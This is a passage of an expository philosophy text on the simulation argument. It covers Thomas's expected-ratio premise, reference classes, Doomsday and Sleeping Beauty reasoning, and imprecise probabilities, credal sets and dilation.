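Readers who think Bostrom showed that we are probably simulated are adding the premise that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Thomas calls this premise High Ratio and objects that we have little evidence for it.

Good evidence for High Ratio is also hard to imagine. Suppose ten billion people discover that they have created ten trillion simulated ones. If they are unsimulated, the ratio is high. But if they live in a simulation, they have never seen the *ground level*, the unsimulated reality that contains the computers, and don't know how many people live there. So their discovery supports High Ratio only if they assume that they are unsimulated, which High Ratio makes improbable.

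Thomas therefore uses a different premise, High Expectation: supposing that I am not simulated, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high. Under that supposition, what we know about physics, computers and human motives is evidence about the people who might run the simulations. The expected ratio can be high even when the actual ratio is probably zero. For example, a 1% probability of ten million simulated people per unsimulated person and a 99% probability of none give an expected ratio of 100,000.

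Thomas doesn't defend High Expectation in detail but thinks Bostrom's estimates of computing power support it. Even on Bostrom's highest estimate of the computation an ancestor simulation requires, a computer with the mass of a large planet could run a million such simulations every second, or about 3 × 10^13 in a year. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that our descendants ever use one such computer to run ancestor simulations for a year, the expected ratio is about 30,000.

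### The remaining premises

If a smoker knows that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, and knows nothing else relevant to her own risk, she should put her odds of developing it at 1 to 14. The rest of Thomas's argument follows the same pattern.

The smoker reasons from a *reference class*, a group she belongs to and whose proportions she knows something about. Thomas's reference class is people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. Thomas can choose the class for convenience, because the conclusion doesn't mention it and any class that makes the premises true will do. In arguments based on the self-sampling assumption, by contrast, different classes can lead to contradictory results.

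*Calibration* is the bland indifference principle expressed as odds. If I know only that I belong to the class and that it contains r simulated people for each unsimulated one, the odds that I am simulated should be r to 1.

*Admissibility* is the premise that the rest of my evidence changes neither the odds that I am simulated nor the expected ratio supposing that I am not. Thomas's description of the class includes the apparent laws of physics, the limits of computing and the course of civilization so far. The remaining evidence is mostly personal detail, like a name and address, which seems irrelevant to both the odds and the ratio.

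### Deriving the inequality

Let S be the claim that I am simulated, U the claim that I am unsimulated, and R the ratio in the reference class. Suppose that I know only that I belong to the class. Calibration then implies, for each possible value r,

Cr(S and R = r) = r × Cr(U and R = r)

Adding up the left side over all values of r gives nearly all of my credence in being simulated. It omits the case in which the class has no unsimulated members, where the ratio is undefined. So

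Cr(S) ≥ Σ r × Cr(U and R = r) = Cr(U) × Σ r × Cr(R = r | U)

The last sum is the expected ratio on the supposition that I am unsimulated. Dividing by Cr(U) gives

Cr(S) / Cr(U) ≥ E[R | U]

The odds that I am simulated are therefore at least as high as that expected ratio, and by admissibility the same holds for someone with all of my evidence. The omitted case, in which the people at the ground level are so unlike us that none of them ever lived on anything like 21st-century Earth, can only raise the odds.

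In Thomas's example, a person supposes that she is unsimulated and, on that supposition, gives a probability of 0.9 to there being no simulated people in the class and 0.1 to there being 100 for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Her credences must then stand in these proportions:

| Possibility | Relative credence |
|---|---|
| No simulations, and she is unsimulated | 9 |
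| 100 simulated people per unsimulated person, and she is unsimulated | 1 |
| 100 simulated people per unsimulated person, and she is simulated | 100 |

The 9 and the 1 come from her probabilities under the supposition, and the 100 comes from calibration. The odds that she is simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

### Two ways to hold a credence of 0.1

The result depends on her holding the 0.1 under the supposition that she is unsimulated. If she has a credence of 0.1 in the high-ratio world without supposing anything about herself, her credence in being simulated is 0.1 × 100/101, or about 0.099. If she holds the 0.1 under the supposition, her credence in being simulated is 100/110, or about 0.91. Her credence in the high-ratio world without the supposition is then 101/110, or about 0.92, even though she gives it only 0.1 under the supposition.

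The gap grows with the number of simulations. In the table, p is the credence that simulations exist:

| p | Simulated people per unsimulated person, if simulations exist | Credence in being simulated, if p is held without the supposition | Credence in being simulated, if p is held under the supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.099 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.99999 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.999 |
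| 0.000001 | 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.5 |

The third column shows the averaged result, which Kipping's method also gives, and the last column shows the plug-in result. So putting means into the formula is legitimate if they come from the person's distribution conditional on being unsimulated.

The inequality is true in both columns. If her credence in the high-ratio world of Thomas's example is 0.1 without the supposition, supposing that she is unsimulated cuts it to 1 in 910, because almost everybody in that world is simulated. The expected ratio under the supposition is then 100/910, or 0.11, and the odds that she is simulated are also 0.11 to 1. The dispute is therefore about the 0.1 rather than the derivation.

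A reason to avoid running simulations also matters much more on the first reading than on the second. If Harris's case for expecting civilizations to abstain persuades someone to cut her credence in simulations from 0.1 to 0.001, her credence in being simulated falls a hundredfold on the first reading and hardly changes on the second. To lower it substantially on the second reading, Harris's argument would have to make her nearly certain that no civilization takes the risk.

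### Which reading the evidence supports

Someone who estimates a 10% probability that our descendants will run simulations usually extrapolates from the history she can see, supposing that this history is real. That is a reason to read her 10% as a credence under that supposition. If she were simulated, she could infer much less about the unsimulated world from her evidence about human politics and computer engineering.

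A principle about chance supports the same reading. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) argues that a person's credence should match a known chance once she knows, for each world that might be actual, exactly which person she is in it and at what time. The test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday either way. If the coin landed tails, the experimenters erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday.

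When Beauty wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. If she learns that it is Monday, she has one possible location in each possible world, so her credence in heads should be one half. The same is true if she instead learns only that it is either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails. Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails must therefore have been equally probable when she woke, so her credence in heads should have been one third.

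Now suppose that the coin has only a 10% chance of tails and that 100 further awakenings follow tails. On learning that it is Monday, Beauty should give tails a credence of 0.1, so she must have given it 0.92 when she woke. The numbers match those in Thomas's simulation example, with Monday in place of life at the ground level. Someone who thinks that Beauty should keep her credence in tails at 0.1 on waking has to say that it should drop to 1 in 910 when she learns that it is Monday. Beauty would then have to give tails that credence even if nobody was going to toss the coin until Monday night.

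That drop has the same form as the Doomsday argument, which treats learning one's place in history as evidence that humanity will end soon. Suppose the number of people who will ever live is equally likely to be 100 billion or 100 quadrillion, and a woman learns that she is the 70 billionth. According to the Doomsday argument, this should multiply her odds that humanity will go extinct early by a million. Thomas replies that she should consider the two totals equally likely after she learns her birth rank, not before.

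So someone who rejects the Doomsday argument for Thomas's reason should keep the 0.1 unchanged under the supposition, at least if the 0.1 is a chance. Peter J. Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, likewise argues that the Doomsday argument fails and the simulation argument succeeds. *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better Than Simulation Arguments* defends the opposite view and uses Doomsday-style reasoning as evidence that we are not simulated.

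But much of our uncertainty about simulations does not concern chances. Whether a computer can be conscious, for example, is a general fact that no future event will decide. Suppose a philosopher finds the arguments on each side equally good, so she is 50% confident that computers can be conscious. She is also sure that if they can, there will be a million simulated people for each unsimulated one. If her 50% is conditional on her being unsimulated, calibration makes her 99.9999% confident that computers can be conscious, without any new argument. Thomas suggests that our ordinary judgments of plausibility also take our own location for granted, which would support this result, but offers that only as a possible extension of the principle about chance. The self-indication assumption gives the same result, and people who reject that assumption will probably reject the result here too.

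One critic of an earlier version of the argument denies that we have to keep the 0.1 under the supposition. Suppose that before she thought about being simulated, a person was 99% sure that humanity would never run simulations and thought there was a 1% chance that it would run an enormous number. To be calibrated, she must consider it enormously more probable that she is one of the simulated people than that she is an unsimulated person whose descendants create them. She can make room for this by shrinking both original credences in proportion, which leaves her almost certain that she is simulated, or she can keep the 99% and shrink only the 1%.

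The critic prefers to shrink only the 1%, and defends this with an extreme case in which everyone has sworn never to run simulations, they appear to be far too expensive, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. If forecasters who assume that we are unsimulated still see one chance in a trillion of 10^18 simulations, the expected ratio is a million, and by Thomas's argument we should be practically certain that we are simulated. It seems absurd to conclude this from so remote a possibility. The critic admits that the alternative has a drawback too, because an unsimulated person who followed it would be confident that humanity will never run large numbers of simulations, however many suitable computers she saw under construction.

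When a future event has a known chance, the critic's alternative has consequences that seem too hard to accept, and the 0.1 belongs in the supposition. For general facts, such as whether computers can be conscious, the evidence doesn't settle which reading is right. A person's answer will depend on whether she thinks a hypothesis deserves more credence if it implies that there are more people like her.

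### How much to include in the reference class

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson describes Rat, who stubbed her toe last night while watching baseball, drinking vodka and thinking about Bostrom's argument. If the reference class contains only people with exactly Rat's evidence, admissibility is trivially true, because she has no evidence except that she belongs to the class. But even a million simulations of her century would probably not include anyone with exactly that evidence, so the expected ratio is far below 1.

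The inequality then gives only a tiny lower bound on Rat's odds of being simulated, which isn't evidence that she is unsimulated. With so narrow a class, the omitted case covers every world in which a simulated person had that evening and no unsimulated person did, and the derivation doesn't limit how probable those worlds are.

High Expectation is easier to defend for a class that includes most people who have ever lived, but a modern person knows many things about herself that aren't true of most people in that class, and some may bear on whether she is simulated. For example, simulators might prefer to simulate interesting lives, so a dull life would be evidence against being simulated. Thomas cites Bostrom's reply that such considerations are weak and speculative, and adds that a dull person could live in a simulation of a whole world run for the sake of its more interesting inhabitants.

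The argument can still work if admissibility is quite far from true. If the expected ratio is a million, and the rest of Rat's evidence is 1,000 times as probable for an unsimulated person as for a simulated one, the odds that she is simulated are still 1,000 to 1.

Weatherson doubts that we have any reason to call such evidence irrelevant. He defines a *suman* as either an unsimulated person who has had an evening like Rat's or a simulated person who hasn't. Hardly anyone has had such an evening, so if more than 90% of people are simulated, roughly the same share are sumans. If Rat matched her credences to both fractions, she would have to be more than 90% confident that she is simulated and more than 85% confident that she is a suman. She could be both only if she had not had that evening, so she would have to be less than 25% confident that she had it, although she remembers it clearly.

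Rat obviously should not set her credence that she is a suman equal to the fraction of sumans, because what she remembers is relevant to whether she is one. Weatherson asks why the same memory should be irrelevant to whether she is simulated. Admissibility requires a reason to think that the memory favours neither side, and merely lacking a reason to think that it favours one is not enough. A partial answer is that ancestor simulations are meant to reproduce human history, so evenings like Rat's should be about as common inside them as outside. This answer depends on what simulators would do, and it would fail for simulations with other purposes.

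### Evidence that only an unsimulated person could have

Weatherson also argues that people with the same experiences may not have the same evidence. On one view, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell the difference. On another, our evidence is the stimulation of our sense organs, and a simulated person has no eyes to stimulate. Thomas cites Bostrom and David Chalmers for the reply that people in a sufficiently detailed simulation do have eyes, because the word "eyes" there refers to whatever they see with.

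That reply works less well for things far from daily life. If we are unsimulated, we apparently know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and that vast regions of it have been lifeless for most of that time. Simulators could save effort by making their universe merely look that way. If the reference class includes only people in universes that really are old and mostly empty, few simulated people qualify and the expected ratio is low. If it also includes people in universes that only look old and mostly empty, an unsimulated person has further evidence that she is unsimulated, and admissibility fails.

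Thomas considers this the most interesting objection and tentatively offers several replies. First, evidence may be a matter of how things appear, and the universe appears old and empty to simulated people too. Second, even if evidence can consist of knowledge, we may not know that the universe is old and empty. The appearances strongly support our being simulated, which makes it improbable that the universe is as old and empty as it looks, and it is hard to know something that the appearances make improbable. Third, even if an unsimulated person's evidence shows that she is unsimulated, it may still be reasonable for her not to rely on it.

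The last reply seems the most useful for deciding what to believe. If everyone concludes that their universe must be real because they know it is old, the unsimulated people are right and all the simulated people whose universes only look old are wrong. Nobody can tell from their own experience which group they are in.

### Arguments that undermine themselves

Birch objects that accepting Bostrom's argument requires selective scepticism. A person must trust her evidence about the physical limits of computers while doubting evidence that seems just as good, such as the evidence that she has human hands. Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, doubts that evidence about computers could support the conclusion at all, because the computers a simulated person has studied may be nothing like the ones that run her world.

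Harris raises a similar problem for civilizations considering whether to run simulations. They might find that computing power is far more abundant than they had thought, but unless they know they are unsimulated, they can infer little from this about the machines that may be simulating them.

Thomas avoids much of this problem by supposing that we are unsimulated. The argument uses evidence about computers only to estimate what would follow from that supposition, and if it is true, the evidence is about real computers. The argument then compares an unsimulated person with the simulated people in the same possible world, so it never uses observations made inside a simulation to describe the ground level.

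Crawford's other objection is that an argument of the same form supports a conflicting conclusion, that each of us is a freak observer like the Boltzmann brains described earlier. Thomas agrees that a similar argument exists for Boltzmann brains but claims only that we are more likely to be simulated people than unsimulated people, and doesn't count freak observers as people. Both conclusions can then be true, but the odds compare only simulated and unsimulated people. In Thomas's example, the credence of 0.91 in being simulated assumes that she is certainly one or the other. If she had a credence of one half in being a freak observer, odds of 10 to 1 would give her a credence of only about 0.45 in being simulated.

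### Infinite populations and infinite expectations

Thomas assumes that the reference class is finite, since the ratio, like f_I, could be undefined in an infinite universe. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* partly solves this problem by comparing two possible places at a time. A person can think she is equally likely to be in either of two places even if the universe has infinitely many others. But this does not give her a credence for being simulated, because equal credences in infinitely many places must each be zero, or their total would exceed 1.

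A very large universe raises another problem even if it is finite, because it may contain exact or nearly exact copies of us. Our evidence then doesn't single out one person in each world, and Thomas accepts that in this case we should favour worlds with more copies of ourselves.

The expected ratio can also be infinite even when every possible ratio is finite. Suppose that, conditional on being unsimulated, a person gives a probability of 1/2 to a ratio of 2, 1/4 to a ratio of 4, 1/8 to a ratio of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected ratio, so the total is infinite and, by the inequality, her credence in being unsimulated must be zero. A limit on the computing power available in the universe would avoid this, but her answer would then depend heavily on the limit and on the probabilities she gives to ratios near it.

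### What finding simulations would show

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene quotes Bostrom's remark that being about to switch on our own ancestor simulations would be strong evidence that we are simulated. Greene agrees that the probability of being simulated is greatest for people in a position to create simulations. Thomas denies that discovering we are about to run such simulations must raise the odds that we are simulated.

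New evidence multiplies the odds that a person is simulated by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the evidence if she is simulated, and that of the evidence if she is not. Suppose the ground-level civilization runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and the process stops there. Only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds contain simulations. Suppose a person then learns that her world contains simulations. The probability of this is 100% if she is at the ground level and about 1% if she is simulated. Thomas credits Peter Lewis with the point that most simulated worlds would probably contain few or no simulations.

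Whether the odds go up or down depends on where they started. Suppose two people both give a probability of 0.1 to this arrangement and 0.9 to there being no simulations at all, but only one of them does so on the supposition that she is unsimulated. Assuming that every world has the same population, their credences in being simulated are:

| | Before the discovery | After finding simulations in her own world |
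|---|---|---|
| 0.1 held without the supposition | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 held under the supposition | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The two people disagreed only about the probability of the world without simulations. The discovery rules out that world, so both end up with odds of 100 to 1. Bostrom and Greene are right about the person in the first row, who had mostly believed that there were no simulations. Thomas is right about the person in the second row, whose odds were 1,010 to 1 before the discovery and fall to 100 to 1.

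The change in the second row also illustrates the trade-off over reference classes. Once she knows that her world contains simulations, she should compare herself only with people whose worlds contain them too, and the expected ratio in that smaller class is 100 instead of 1,010.

Thomas adds that a visitor to a laboratory would see only machines that appear to be running simulations. This observation would raise the odds that she is simulated only if simulated people were more likely than unsimulated people to make it, and Thomas sees no reason to think they would be much more likely.

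Harris reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. By itself, success in running a simulation favours some versions of the simulation hypothesis and counts against others. But Harris thinks simulators would have good reason to protect themselves by forbidding further simulations. If so, success is evidence that we are not simulated.

Bostrom's remark was about people who are about to switch on a simulation, and their odds of being simulated can be very different from those of people who have already done so. Greene imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who writes a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. The program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run simulations herself. Suppose the real Margaret would run the program, and at least a million of the simulated ones would make the same decision. Then a Margaret who is about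 to start the program should think the odds are at least a million to one that she is simulated. If she starts it and is still there afterwards, she can conclude that she is not.

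## Ranges and sets of probabilities in place of a single distribution

Anyone who replaces a point estimate of f_I with a distribution has to decide how far down the distribution goes, and nobody has ever observed a posthuman civilization that could help with the decision. Suppose every civilization becomes posthuman and the interested ones run a million ancestor simulations each. With a log-uniform distribution for f_I that ends at 1, a person who averages f_sim gets these credences in being simulated:

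| Lower limit for f_I | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.95 |
| 10^-9 | 0.67 |
| 10^-12 | 0.50 |
| 10^-18 | 0.33 |
| 10^-24 | 0.25 |

A critic can fairly object that she has only moved the false precision from the value of f_I to the claim that it isn't below 10^-12. Instead of choosing one distribution, she could report the whole range of results, 0.25 to 0.95. If she can't rule out that something stops every civilization from running simulations, she might also include a distribution on which f_I is certainly zero, which would lower the bottom of the range to 0.

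### Multiplying intervals

An *interval estimate* gives a lowest and a highest value for a parameter, with no probabilities attached. To multiply intervals of positive numbers, one multiplies the lowest values together to get the lowest product, and the highest values together to get the highest. Suppose a person splits the path to an AI catastrophe into six conditional steps, as Carlsmith did, and will say only that each step has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of catastrophe is then between 0.1^6, which is one in a million, and 0.9^6, which is about 0.53. This interval contains Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, as well as the 1.6% and 18.7% that Bates calculated from a single survey.

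The interval is so wide because the highest value for each of the six steps is nine times the lowest, which makes the highest product 9^6, or 531,441, times the lowest. Even if she were sure that every step lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the product would range from 0.4% to 4.7%.

The product reaches one in a million, the low end of the interval, only if all six steps have their lowest value. To dismiss that combination as improbable, she needs probabilities for the values of the steps, which she declined to give. She also needs a view about whether the steps' values tend to be low or high together. If one fact, such as how hard it is to align AI, could push all six down at once, the lowest combination is not far-fetched.

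### Two exact probabilities with an unknown connection

A range can appear even when every input is exact. Suppose two events have probabilities p and q, and nobody knows how they are related. The probability that both happen then satisfies

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because two events can't happen together more often than either one happens. The lower bound holds because, if p and q add up to more than 1, the events must overlap by at least the excess. If p and q are both 0.5, the probability of both events is anywhere from 0 to 0.5. For the two rocket launches, that probability was 0.25 if the launches were independent, 0.41 if they shared a design and 0.09 if one rocket had a good engine and the other a bad one.

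The probability that at least one of the events happens is at least the larger of p and q, and at most p + q, or 1 if p + q is greater than 1. The same reasoning works for more than two events. Ten routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of disaster if they are independent, 5% if they all happen together or not at all, and 50% if no two can happen together. If four layers of protection each fail with probability 50%, the probability of destruction, which requires all four to fail, is 6.25% if the failures are independent, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 50% if we don't know how they are related.

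The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses these bounds to argue that someone who knows only p and q goes beyond her evidence if she picks one number for the combination. That is right, but people usually know more than p and q. For example, the outsider who learns that both rockets share a design can rule out everything below 0.25, because a shared design can only make the two results agree more often.

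### Credal sets

Intervals leave out how the parameters are connected. A *credal set*, a term introduced by the philosopher Isaac Levi, can keep that information. It is a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns a probability to every claim in question. Philosophers often describe the set as a committee whose members each have a complete and precise opinion, and a person who uses one believes only what all the members agree on. A claim's *lower probability* is the lowest that any member gives it, and its *upper probability* is the highest. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule. The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory at length in a 1991 book.

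Daniel Ellsberg's urn from 1961 holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. The ranges alone would allow blue and yellow to both have a probability of 2/3, but a set of distributions can also represent the fact that the two must add up to 2/3, because they do so in every distribution in the set.

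Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red, so no single distribution fits both. A credal set fits both, because both preferred bets have a known probability. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead attribute these preferences to a reasonable suspicion that anyone who offers a bet has an advantage.

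If interested civilizations run a million simulations each, Bostrom's three-way conclusion holds under every distribution, and therefore for every member of a credal set. The lower probability that at least one alternative is true is then 1, although the lower probability of each alternative may be 0.

### The case for sets and the problem of learning

The philosopher James Joyce separates the balance of evidence, which is how strongly it favours one side, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. Someone who has seen a coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses has weighty evidence, and her credence in heads should be 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also has balanced evidence, but Joyce thinks 0.5 would misrepresent it and would instead use the whole range of credences from 0 to 1.

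A distribution over the coin's chance of heads can distinguish the two coins, as in Pearl's example of the gambler's coin, because a few tosses would change the credence in heads for the unfamiliar coin much more than for the familiar one. So Joyce's distinction doesn't by itself require sets. But a distribution doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, because the two bets have the same expected value. That counts against distributions only if the preference is reasonable.

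An argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler is harder to answer. A person who knows nothing about a quantity might spread her probability evenly over its possible values, but her probability is then uneven over the reciprocal, which describes the same thing. Climate scientists have this problem with how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls. For f_I, an even spread over the fraction gave a credence in being simulated of 0.99999, while an even spread over its logarithm gave 0.5 when the range began at 10^-12. A set that contains every distribution doesn't favour either description.

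However, a person who uses that set can't learn from evidence. Suppose its probabilities that she is simulated cover everything from 0 to 1, and she gets evidence that is 1,000 times as probable if she is unsimulated as if she is simulated. Every probability except 0 and 1 falls, but the set still covers the whole range, because the probabilities that started extremely close to 1 fill the gaps left by the others. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. A range of 25% to 95% would have shrunk to between 0.03% and 1.9%.

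The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Walley accepts the result and recommends sets that are nearly but not entirely uninformative. On either view, it was a mistake to include a distribution that gives f_I = 0 a probability of 1, because only an observation to which it gives zero probability could change that. If every distribution in the set gives f_I = 0 a probability of at most one half, the lower end of the original range rises from 0 to 0.125.

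But someone has to defend both the one half and the limit of 10^-24. Lowering that limit to 10^-100 would reduce the bottom of the original range from 0.25 to 0.06. The edges of a set are as precise as the distribution it replaced, so the critic can repeat the objection. Some philosophers reply that the edges should be vague. General principles, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, might also rule out the most extreme members without singling out one distribution.

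### Imprecise credences about who one is

Credal sets also affect the step from f_sim to a credence in being simulated. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that a person should give equal credence to being either of two people in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable, a principle much like Bostrom's bland indifference principle. In one of his examples, O'Leary is locked in the boot of a car and wakes briefly at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. Elga says that O'Leary should be 50% confident on waking that it is one o'clock.

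Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that this confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give every slot on a fair wheel the same precise probability, but O'Leary has no such reason, only a lack of information. Weatherson thinks ignorance shouldn't produce a precise guide to action. The symmetry between the two times requires only that O'Leary treat them alike, and he does that if his credence in each ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

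Weatherson also shows that equal credences lead to conflicting probabilities when there are infinitely many people. Dr Evil makes infinitely many copies of Morgan and erases each copy's memory every fifty years, forever. The copy's number is on her left leg in invisible ink, and the number of erasures so far is on her right leg. If the left number is 57, there are 58 right numbers that don't exceed it and infinitely many that do, so equal credences give a probability of 0 that the left number is at least as large as the right one. The same holds for every left number. But if Morgan starts from the right number, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1. With ranges in place of equal credences, neither calculation works.

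How much this weakens the simulation argument depends on how wide the ranges are. Suppose 99 of 100 people with the same experiences are simulated. If a person's credal set includes every distribution over which of the hundred she is, her credence in being simulated ranges from 0 to 1. If no distribution in the set makes any one of them more than twice as likely as another, the range is 0.98 to 0.995. With a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, a distribution would have to make her a million times as likely to be a given unsimulated person as a given simulated one to reach even odds.

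### Is the ratio inscrutable?

In 2008 the philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that the probability of a high ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is inscrutable, meaning that nobody can estimate it. Bostrom doesn't address this objection in his 2009 reply, *The Simulation Argument*. He says he never claimed the ratio was high, and that he believes we are probably not simulated.

Bostrom can reach his three-way conclusion without answering Brueckner, but he needs an answer to support his belief that we are probably not simulated. If the probability of a high ratio could be anything from 0 to 1, the bland indifference principle implies that the credence in being simulated could be almost anything too.

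Thomas points out that the objection doesn't affect *Simulation Expectation*, which uses the expected ratio on the supposition that one is unsimulated. The same range of inputs matters far less there. Suppose simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones a million to one if there are simulations, and the distributions in the set give simulations a probability anywhere from 0.001 to 0.9. If those probabilities are conditional on being unsimulated, the odds of being simulated are between 1,000 to 1 and 900,000 to 1, so every distribution gives being simulated a probability of at least 99.9%. If they are unconditional, the probability of being simulated also ranges from 0.001 to 0.9.

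Brueckner could still press the objection against Thomas's premise by saying that the set should include distributions that, even under the supposition, assign simulations a probability below one in a million. Someone who finds it barely credible that computers could be conscious might want to include them.

In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a related doubt, asking why we would be entitled to any prior views about simulators' aims. He adds that the computers running the simulations might have come from random fluctuations of matter, with nobody in charge of them. His doubt matters most where an argument depends on what simulators choose to simulate, for example whether dull lives are as common inside simulations as outside. Thomas's argument avoids part of the doubt by supposing that we are unsimulated.

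### Learning that widens the range

Updating a credal set can widen its range, an effect called *dilation*. The standard example comes from the philosopher Roger White. Let X be the claim that some civilization will run ancestor simulations, and suppose the members of a person's set give it credences from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that only the writing shows, and tosses it.

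Before she looks, every member gives heads a probability of 0.5. Then she sees "X" facing up, which means the coin has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. Each member's credence in heads therefore becomes equal to that member's credence in X, and the range for heads widens from exactly 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.9. The range would have been the same if "not X" had come up, because a member with a credence of 0.9 in X would have moved to 0.1 for heads, and a member with 0.1 would have moved to 0.9.

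White finds this absurd. A sentence that she knows almost nothing about seems irrelevant to how the coin landed, and she knows before looking that her credence in heads will range from 0.1 to 0.9 whatever she sees. Under the martingale property, her present credence equals the average of her expected future credences, so it seems her credence should already range that widely.

Defenders of sets reply that each member satisfies the martingale property. The member that moves to 0.9 after "X" moves to 0.1 after "not X", and these average 0.5. The interval is the same after either result, but the set isn't, because the members with high probabilities after one result have low ones after the other. If several people with different precise opinions about X watched the toss, they would reasonably go from agreeing about heads to disagreeing.

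Weatherson has an example in which dilation seems natural. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on whichever of six horses has that number. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears a party next door and realizes that Mack has won. Until then, her probability that the die showed 2 was 1/6. Now it equals her probability that horse 2 won. If the probabilities in her set for that horse range from 5% to 60%, her probability that the die showed 2 now has the same range.

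Weatherson uses this against Elga's argument for indifference. In Elga's example, Al goes to sleep, and researchers duplicate him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. If it lands heads, only Al wakes, and if it lands tails, only the duplicate does. Elga holds that whoever wakes should still be 10% confident of heads. Weatherson replies that whoever wakes has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his uncertainty about who he is carries over to the coin. If Weatherson is right, Thomas's principle about matching credences to known chances is in doubt too, because it also requires 10% confidence in heads.

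Dilation can make information harmful. Suppose the person watching White's coin could win $12 on heads and lose $10 on tails, which is worth $1 on average before she looks. After she looks, the bet's expected value ranges from a loss of $7.80 to a gain of $9.80 across the probabilities in her set. If she is cautious she will refuse the bet, and so would have done better not to look. For someone with a single distribution, free information never has a negative expected value. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two ways to avoid this, by changing the rule for updating or by restricting which sets of probabilities are reasonable.

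### Choosing with a credal set

When the best option differs across the probabilities in the set, a person needs a rule for choosing. Suppose her credence in some claim H ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and she can choose a bet that pays $10 if H is true, a bet that pays $10 if H is false, or $4 for certain.

| Rule | Which options she may choose | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | any, unless another option is better according to every member | all three |
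| Levi's rule (main condition) | any that is best according to at least one member | either bet |
| Worst case | the one whose lowest expected value is highest | the $4 |
| Midpoint | the best one for a credence in the middle of the range | either bet |

The certain $4 is never the best option, because whatever the probability of H is, one of the two bets has an expected value of at least $5. But neither bet is better than the $4 under every probability in the set, so maximality allows choosing the $4. The worst-case rule requires it, because each bet's lowest expected value across the set is only $1.

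Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule of this kind works. A person whose credence in H ranges from 10% to 80% learns that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever she thinks about H. The expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality therefore allows her to refuse each bet as it comes, and the worst-case rule, applied to one bet at a time, requires her to refuse both.

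The midpoint rule avoids the mistake, but Elga thinks it defeats the purpose of having a range. A person who couldn't justify a credence of exactly 45% in H has to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga also rejects a rule that narrows the range after each choice. If it might rain, and both a raincoat and a suede jacket are reasonable, putting on the raincoat shouldn't make anyone more confident of rain. A person also can't rely on a plan to take bet B after refusing bet A, because if she cares only about money, bet B offers her the same prospects whether or not she ever heard of bet A.

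Other philosophers showed that at least one rule for credal sets does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele instead answer Elga by accepting that refusing both can be reasonable. They add that his argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be compared, which is too strong a conclusion. But their defence doesn't explain why someone who could foresee the whole sequence of bets should be content to pass up a guaranteed $5.

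A simpler reply to credal sets is that acting requires a single probability, since someone who declines to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if an event occurs is behaving as if the event's probability were below 30%. Keynes thought practical people have to behave this way even about matters for which there is no scientific basis for a probability. A single choice is always consistent with some probability, but several choices together may not be consistent with any, as in Ellsberg's urn problem. Small improvements can also distinguish a person who considers two options equally good from one who can't compare them. Adding a dollar to one option settles the choice for the first person but may not for the second.

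So a person only has to choose, and she can do that without a single probability. The better argument for having one is that choices that fit a single probability never leave her certain to be worse off than other available choices would have, as refusing both of Elga's bets does. She can have that benefit and still doubt that her probability is the one her evidence supports, which is the kind of doubt Dorst attributes to the juror.

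### Ranges and policy on AI risk

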